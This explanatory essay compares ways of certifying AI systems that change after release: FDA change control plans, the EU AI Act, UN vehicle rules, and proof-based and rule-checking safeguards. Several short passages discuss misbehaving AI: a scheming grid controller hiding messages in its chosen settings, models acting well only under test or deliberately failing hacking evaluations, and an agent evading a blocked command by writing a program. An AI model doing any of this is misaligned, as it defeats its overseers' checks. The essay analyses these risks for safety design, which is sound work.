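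In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive-care patients. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and its plan permits retraining that reduces false alarms as long as detection falls by no more than 2 percentage points. The manufacturer can release a version that meets these conditions without a new submission. But if the retrained model also predicts emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan included no tests of prediction.

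A listed change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

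### Fibresolve, from plan to update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, reads CT scans of the lungs. It reports either that a scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease, or that the result is inconclusive. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the first version flagged 55 per cent of patients who had IPF (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of those who did not (a specificity of 82 per cent). These figures are for scans with slices no thicker than 3 millimetres, the only kind the device may read.

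The FDA disagreed with the study's targets. Imvaria had compared sensitivity with the results of a cautious expert panel, but specificity with a fixed figure of 80 per cent. Both choices favoured the device. The agency still found "a small probable benefit" and authorised the device. Because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, it required another study on modern scans once the device was on sale.

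FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan for Imvaria's Fibresolve on 7 November. The plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs alongside the CT scan. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the previous one, in statistical tests like those used for the original device. The public summary assesses all three changes in almost the same way: the risk is worse performance, and the safeguard is testing the model and the code. It does not discuss what might go wrong when Imvaria combines the changes.

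In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), including Imvaria's chief executive, describe an update made under the plan. They say the plan was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's 2025 clearance describes it as an addition. Version 2 combines the original network with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

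The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Correct results | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: patients with IPF | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| All scans: patients without IPF | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |
| Thin-slice scans: patients with IPF | 22 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Thin-slice scans: patients without IPF | 80 of 97 | 82 of 97 |

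These differences are too small to establish that version 2 is better, but the plan only required evidence that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse. For sensitivity, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed easily.

The researchers tested version 2 against fixed thresholds as well as the 10-point margin, which seems generous for a test that finds fewer than half of all cases. Sensitivity had to be above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. To show at the usual 5 per cent significance level that sensitivity exceeds 30 per cent, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients. Version 1 found 34, so a version that found two fewer would have failed, and in this case the fixed threshold protected patients better than the margin did.

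The comparison's weakness is that it used the same 300 patients whose results had supported the original authorisation, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an independent validation. It is a fair way to compare two versions, but it cannot resolve the FDA's doubt about modern scans. Reusing the same patients for every update would also weaken the test, as with any reused set of examples.

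### What would need a new submission

Several plausible improvements to Fibresolve would fall outside the plan. The plan requires the software to keep its original input, so a version that worked from blood tests alone would not qualify. A version for children would not qualify either, nor would one that claimed to rule out IPF, since the device's labelling forbids that use.

Prognosis is a less obvious case. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite research in which a Fibresolve model that used clinical data also predicted which patients with lung disease would die. The network might need little or no change to make this prediction, but reporting it to doctors would give the device a new purpose. As with the intensive-care alarm, a maker can need a new approval to make a new claim about the same software.

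### How many plans exist, and whether any device learns in service

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. A list of changes was reported for 90 per cent of these plans, a protocol for 83 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. The researchers worked from FDA databases, and manufacturers may withhold trade secrets from public summaries. Some of the missing parts may therefore exist in confidential documents, which doctors and patients cannot check.

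*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices. The two studies probably counted differently, because if both were right and used the same definitions, only 15 devices would have received plans in 2023 and 2025 together.

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on these updates. When the guidance first came out, in December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms and that the FDA has authorised no generative AI devices. Neither source identifies an authorised device that learns continuously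 in service. Fibresolve does not learn this way, since Imvaria trains and tests each version before release.

A change control plan works because somebody can list the changes in advance and write a test for each. If an agent invents its own changes, the FDA has nothing definite to review. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats these plans as the key to regulating everything up to agents that direct their own improvement, but the plans can't cover agents of that kind.

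Developers might also let an AI model judge which update is best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such a judge, and proposes that clinicians evaluate the chosen updates independently. This seems necessary, because a model trained to score well with a judge can learn the judge's mistakes. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how to evaluate a supervisory AI agent but does not say what evidence an update chosen by one would need.

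### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the US leaves such decisions to agencies for particular sectors, whereas the EU's AI Act sets general rules for "high-risk" systems. Most medical AI is classed as high-risk and must also comply with the EU's medical device rules.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned update that makes the screen easier to read would normally not affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, so it would need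 no new assessment.

The Act adds an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant. A statement that the weights will change as new data arrive would probably not satisfy this requirement on its own, because it would describe almost any learning system. The Act does not set a numerical limit on how much a system may change.

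Providers of systems that keep learning must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data that the system later learns from. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, a scanner flags 55 of them, and doctors order a confirming test only for flagged patients. The other 45 are recorded as healthy. Training the scanner on these records reinforces its mistakes, and testing it against them gives a sensitivity of 100 per cent. One way to reduce the risk is to run the confirming test on a random sample of patients the scanner did not flag.

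Who checks the plan depends on the product. For many high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the provider does the assessment itself, so it both writes the list of permitted changes and decides whether the list is adequate. For riskier medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body must do the assessment. A hospital that substantially modifies a system, which could include retraining it on its own patients' data, takes on the provider's legal duties.

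These rules do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

### Certifying the update process for cars

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval system. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority grants "type approval" to a vehicle design, and the manufacturer then builds cars to match it. Wireless updates can change those cars after they are sold.

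Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, an authority or its technical service examines a manufacturer's software update management system and issues a certificate that lasts for up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, find out which other systems an update could affect, and confirm that the update is compatible with each car that will receive it. It must also protect updates from tampering. If a wireless update fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

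The manufacturer must assess and record whether each update affects anything covered by the type approval. Suppose a car is approved to drive itself in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. An update that changes the colour of the map doesn't affect the approval, so the manufacturer can release it. An update that lets the car drive itself at 130 km/h changes an approved function, so the manufacturer must apply to the authority for an extension or a new approval.

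An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software to the approval. The X stands for the regulation, so the software for automated lane keeping under Regulation 157 has an R157SWIN. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up which software versions the manufacturer has recorded under it. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new type approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore run different software if the manufacturer has judged the difference irrelevant to the approval.

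Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. This definition includes a retrained network that a company sends to its cars, but not a controller that adjusts its own gains on the road, because there is no package to assess. The authority would have to assess that behaviour when it approved the controller.

### Monitoring automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited use of the system to speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, correct the weaknesses they reveal, and report critical ones to the authority. A recorder in the car logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The records must also allow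 investigators to identify the software present at the time, so that they can link an incident to a particular release. A combined safety record such as Waymo's does not separate incidents by release.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that covers more than lane keeping, for a vote in June. The draft relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road. Monitoring and reporting work only if manufacturers recognise which incidents are relevant.

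### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) that regulators revise the approval itself as evidence arrives. A certificate would list permitted pairs of uses and contexts, such as "deliver parcels" in "suburbs with good radio coverage", and regulators would add or remove pairs over time. They drew the idea from the way the FDA approves drugs, first for limited use under close supervision and later for wider use.

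Testing would have three stages, and a system could move back as well as forward:

- In early-phase testing, engineers build a formal model and check the design in the laboratory.
- In transitional testing, they put the system into difficult real or realistic situations, under close control, to find out where it fails.
- In confirmatory testing, people use the system within its permitted pairs while engineers watch for failures, including cases where it works as designed but does not do what users want.

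The main example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its radio link, but must not land on a delivery robot that shares the area. The model has two unknowns, the probability p₁ of losing the link and the probability p₂ of regaining it. A model checker finds the best flight plan for many values of p₁ and p₂ and calculates how often the drone would complete its delivery without an incident.

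The designers first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, and the model predicts that at least about 93 per cent of missions will succeed. If later tests show that the two numbers differ, the designers return to the first stage and repeat the analysis with both values. They might conclude that the drone is acceptable only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which might be true in suburbs but not in a city centre. To include the city centre, they could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers, or restrict landings to flat roofs. With roof landings, the drone can avoid the robot whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but it may wait so long for a safe moment to cross that battery life becomes a concern.

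Using a model this way is attractive because it replaces an argument about "cities" with a quantity that someone can measure. The comparison with drugs is weaker. A drug's composition stays the same while doctors learn where it works, so early trials remain evidence about the product on sale. A learning drone may change between stages, so earlier results may describe a different drone. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that the FDA's procedures cannot be used directly for software, but treat them as proof that staged approval is possible. Their method would still need a rule for when a changed drone must go back a stage.

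### What each approach keeps fixed

| Approach | What is fixed | Who checks a change | What triggers a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Intended use, permitted changes, tests and pass marks | The manufacturer, using a protocol that the FDA reviewed | A significant change that is not in the plan or does not follow the protocol |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and legal requirements | The provider, with a notified body for some products | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
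| UN Regulation 156 | The certified update process and the type-approved functions | The manufacturer first, then the authority if the approval is affected | An update that affects the type approval |
| Dynamic certification | The permitted uses and contexts, until the next revision | Designers and regulators together | A new use or context, or evidence that the model was wrong |

An FDA plan is the closest of these to a meta-model, since it defines in advance what the device may become. Regulation 156 certifies that the company can tell which versions need approval, rather than approving future versions itself. This makes it more flexible but also more dependent on the company's judgement. In all three legal systems, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether its change needs outside review, and it has a commercial reason to decide that review is unnecessary.

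### When small changes add up

Even if each update is minor, after 50 of them the device may have little in common with the one the regulator examined. If each version may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last, an alarm that detects 90 per cent of emergencies could detect only 70 per cent after ten updates. The FDA advises comparing every version with the original as well, which, with the same margin, would keep detection at 88 per cent or above.

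Many devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. The law requires the comparison to use the earlier device as it was before any changes under its plan. Once the FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, however, that version can serve as the standard for comparison. At that point the FDA looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to review the changes made under the plan again. The standard can therefore move further from the device that was examined most thoroughly, even if each clearance is reasonable.

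Average accuracy also hides changes for individual patients. Fibresolve's two versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of the 300 patients, so ten results changed. The totals imply that eight of these went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, which is an overall improvement. But if ten updates each changed the results of a different ten patients, 100 of the 300 would get a different answer from version 1's, possibly with no change in overall accuracy. A doctor who had learned which kinds of scan the software misread would be relying on outdated experience.

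The European and UN rules are more exposed to this problem. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change", which encourages providers to consider updates one at a time. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer can release many updates under one RXSWIN if it judges each irrelevant to the type approval. An authority could reconstruct the whole sequence from the manufacturer's records, but only if someone decided to examine them. When the certificate is renewed every three years, the authority re-examines the update process but not the updated car.

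How serious the objection is depends on the evidence for each step. If a proof shows that every permitted change preserves a behaviour bound, it covers any number of changes, but the risks of error in repeated statistical tests add up. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an AI analyst judges one study after another while its method keeps changing. The paper's approach is meant to control false positives over the analyst's lifetime, and it lets the analyst pass a study to a human expert.

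A regulator could limit the total change to a medical device since its last independent examination. Imvaria, for example, might have to test Fibresolve on new patients once 5 per cent of its results on a fixed set of scans differed from those of the version the FDA last examined. Version 2, with 3.3 per cent of results changed, would be within the limit, but another update of the same size could exceed it.

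## Proposals to certify general-purpose AI

The change control plans for medical devices depend on a narrow intended use. A general-purpose AI model can write software, give medical advice and operate other programs, and nobody can list all its uses. Developers mostly rely on sets of test questions and on "red teams", people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that such testing can't give enough confidence, because a tester who finds no fault may simply have missed it. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got round its precautions within a day. A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test.

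### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", places a proof between the AI and the world. The AI may propose anything, but its output takes effect only if it passes a check that has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally using levels of risk that society has agreed on.
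- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the output meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should be conservative where it is uncertain. As in Simplex, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the untrusted part works.

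Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees the approach needs.

### Balancing a small grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the idea to electricity. Engineers would turn rules such as "always maintain so many minutes of backup power" into equations, and an AI system would have to prove that its proposed actions satisfy them. A separate program would check the proof, and operators would monitor whether the real grid still matched its mathematical model.

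Suppose an AI controller sets the output of a town's gas plant for the next hour. The town also has a wind farm and a battery.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| World model | Demand stays between 90 and 110 MW, and wind power between 20 and 40 MW. The gas plant delivers the chosen output, up to 75 MW. The battery holds 40 MWh and can supply up to 30 MW. Operators can switch off surplus wind power. |
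| Specification | Supply always meets demand, and the battery ends the hour with at least 7.5 MWh, enough for 15 minutes at full power. |
| Verifier | A program that works out the worst case and records the calculation as a certificate. |

If the controller proposes 60 MW of gas, the worst case is high demand with little wind:

- Power needed from the battery: 110 − 20 − 60 = 30 MW, which it can just supply.
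- Energy left after an hour: 40 − 30 = 10 MWh, which is more than 7.5.

The proposal passes. A proposal of 55 MW would save fuel, but the verifier rejects it because the battery might have to supply 35 MW. The checker only has to repeat two lines of arithmetic.

A model of a real grid would need far more detail, including the capacity of each power line, changes in voltage and frequency within fractions of a second, equipment failures, switches that disconnect plants automatically, and the actions of human operators in an emergency.

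### Proofs enforced by hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They propose using AI to discover useful algorithms, then turning these into ordinary programs that carry proofs of compliance. Computer chips would run only programs with such a proof. Secure hardware would apply similar checks before a drone could fly or a machine could synthesise DNA. "Meta-contracts" would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

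Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that takes a neural network that has learned to add and extracts its method as readable code. The verification language Dafny then proves that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But many of the tasks for which people use neural networks, such as recognising pedestrians, lack the complete definition that addition has.

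Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, but a proof establishes impossibility only under its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also needs a global standard, since a chip maker outside the scheme could sell chips that run any software.

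### What Britain's programme is building now

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show AI working in industry behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the programme changed course because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools because many of the capabilities it had meant to develop seemed likely to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme now aims to produce open-source software that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs,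 and that people can use to inspect them.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will be in cybersecurity, and a planned second round of funding for physical systems will not go ahead. Existing projects continue, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents.

Results in physical industries are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Another is working on using reinforcement learning to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators have not adopted reinforcement learning for this because it lacks safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs: a method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid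 by adjusting their power use. Neither team has announced a controller that runs a real grid or supply chain under a checked certificate.

### Modelling people and institutions

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the most serious risks. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one simplified cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, the modeller would have to know who will eventually read it and how they will react.

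Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it never rules out anything that can happen. The grid model cannot predict when anyone will boil a kettle, but it needs only the range from 90 to 110 MW. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing everything they might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. Proving a narrower claim can also avoid the problem. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens needs no model of the body.

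This answer works well for the grid, where only people's total consumption matters, but much less well for a chatbot. If the model allows every possible human reaction, almost any reply might lead to harm, and the verifier will reject nearly everything. Ruling out some reactions would require a reliable theory of human psychology, which nobody has.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. They may be right, but the AI's model might be stored in billions of weights that no person can audit.

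### Writing a formula for harm

People disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a measurable substitute for harm can fail once a capable system optimises for it. If the grid's specification measured the harm from power cuts by counting complaints, the controller could satisfy it by cutting off the people least likely to complain.

Ammann replies that engineers can specify which states to avoid in a particular setting without defining harm in general. Other approaches to AI safety also require someone to decide what the AI should aim for, and a written specification at least lets outsiders challenge the choice. This argument is convincing for voltage limits and lists of pathogens. However, it leads to certificates for narrow products that general-purpose AI helps to build, which is how Dalrymple describes the aim of the British programme in 2025. Such certificates do not cover a general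 assistant that answers whatever people ask.

### From the model to the world

Dickson illustrates the gap between proof and reality with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal bugs. They did not prove that it would land safely, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more abstract worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. For a power grid, a much more likely problem is that the model omits an overloaded cable.

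Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error in the grid model is at most one in a million each second, the guarantee is 99.6 per cent for an hour, 92 per cent for a day and 7 per cent for a 30-day month. Approving one hour at a time helps only if operators compare the model with new measurements before each renewal and correct it when necessary. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods for learning models whose error can be measured, but an error measured in ordinary weather may be a poor guide to the error in a storm.

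In a comment on Ammann's reply, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of advocates who present the guarantee as unconditional. But a guarantee that depends on a world model still needs a monitor to check its assumptions, just as Rushby's theorems do.

### The price of tight limits

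Cautious assumptions make the system less useful. If engineers widen the grid's demand range to 80–120 MW, the gas plant must produce at least 70 MW instead of 60, and the town pays for the extra fuel even though demand rarely goes that high.

Preventing hidden messages can restrict the AI even more. Any whole number of megawatts from 60 to 75 would satisfy the original specification, so a scheming controller could send an accomplice four bits an hour by choosing among the 16 settings. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the specification asks for the lowest setting that passes, the controller can only answer 60 or decline. But many useful tasks, such as drafting a letter, have no single correct answer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop verified software, but argues that giving up generally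 capable AI for it would be uncompetitive.

Like the air traffic system that grounds every aircraft, an AI that refuses every task satisfies any list of prohibitions. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore proposes two bounds:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

Here L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce. It must include everything in L_min, the behaviours the system has to be capable of, and nothing outside L_max, the behaviours it is permitted. The lower bound rules out a system that refuses every task, but it does not guarantee that a system able to do a task will do it on time.

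### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a strong argument against this approach. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, had taken about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI can now do much of this work. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark in which language models had to write programs from formal specifications, with proofs that a computer could check. They completed 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved considerably since then. Investors are also interested. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London start-up raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys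 its safety rules.

Verified software has also done well under attack and in testing. In DARPA's HACMS programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues reported that they had used randomly generated programs to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. After six processor-years of testing, they had found no translation errors in the verified part of one compiler, CompCert. The few errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

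Proofs that machines can produce quickly make it more practical to verify a system again after every change and to use more detailed models, but the specification can still be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct. An AI that searches hard for any program with a valid proof may well find such a loophole. Similarly, if the town's battery supplies only 25 MW in cold weather, the certificate for 60 MW is misleading.

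Ammann writes in a 2026 plan that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier. AI can help people examine these, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, but someone still has to decide which one expresses what people want.

### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as sending an email, running code or moving money. Software can check each proposed action against written rules before carrying it out, even without a model of the world.

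Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced a language for such rules in *AgentSpec* (2025). Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. For example, when an agent proposes a bank transfer, a rule might require the user's approval if the recipient is new and the amount exceeds £1,000. In their tests, the rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by agents doing household tasks. They also kept automated vehicles within the law in every driving scenario tested. The checks took only milliseconds.

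The quality of the rules mattered a great deal. Rules written by an OpenAI model identified 87 per cent of the risky code and 71 per cent of the hazardous household actions, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

Such rules can refer to the proposed action, its details and, if the checker keeps records, earlier actions. They suit safety properties such as "never delete the database without making a backup first". They cannot express "never mislead the user", because no available test can determine whether an action is misleading. The checker must also control every route to the same result. If a rule blocks only the agent's delete command, the agent might write a program that deletes the files.

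### New memory, new tools and a new model

Gopinath points out that the same model can have different effects when its memory, tools or permissions change. For example, advice to pay a bill is fairly harmless until the agent can make the payment itself. Such changes affect a certificate based on tests of the agent differently from one based on a checker that controls the agent's actions.

| Change | Certificate based on testing the agent | Certificate based on checking every action |
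|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps memories between tasks | Tests that began with an empty memory may not predict its behaviour | The bound still holds if the rules cover any proposal the agent might make |
| The agent gets a new tool | The tests do not cover the new actions | The bound may fail until engineers write rules for the tool |
| A new model replaces the old one | The evidence describes the old model | The bound still holds, but engineers must test whether the agent is still useful |

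The checker must keep its records through these changes. Suppose an agent may transfer at most £1,000 a day and has already transferred £900 when engineers replace its model. If the replacement also resets the running total, the agent can transfer another £1,000, bringing the day's total to £1,900. Gopinath therefore defines the two bounds separately for each version of the system but applies them to the system's whole recorded history. Pending actions and existing commitments still apply to a new version, and revising a bound cannot erase an earlier violation.

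Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend keeping versioned contracts that state what each AI component assumes and the conditions its outputs should satisfy, and updating them along with the model, its training data and its operating domain. They list certification over a system's whole life as an open problem.

### Safety cases and audits

Where no formal specification exists, developers can use an assurance case, usually called a safety case in this field. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed that developers of the most capable models link the claims in a safety case to measurements, so that software can flag a claim when new results undermine it. They illustrate this with a case about cyberattacks. A developer might argue that a model cannot give attackers much help because it fails a set of hacking tasks. If the model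 starts passing them after gaining a new tool, the developer has to reopen the claim and perhaps restrict the model.

This handles change better than a report written once before release, and it doesn't need a world model. But the measurements are still tests, so the case has the weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. If a model deliberately did badly on the hacking tasks, the claim would still stand.

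Current laws deal mainly with developers' procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results and followed its own release rules. A company could still pass with a dangerous model if it chose the wrong tests, or fail with a harmless one because it kept poor records.
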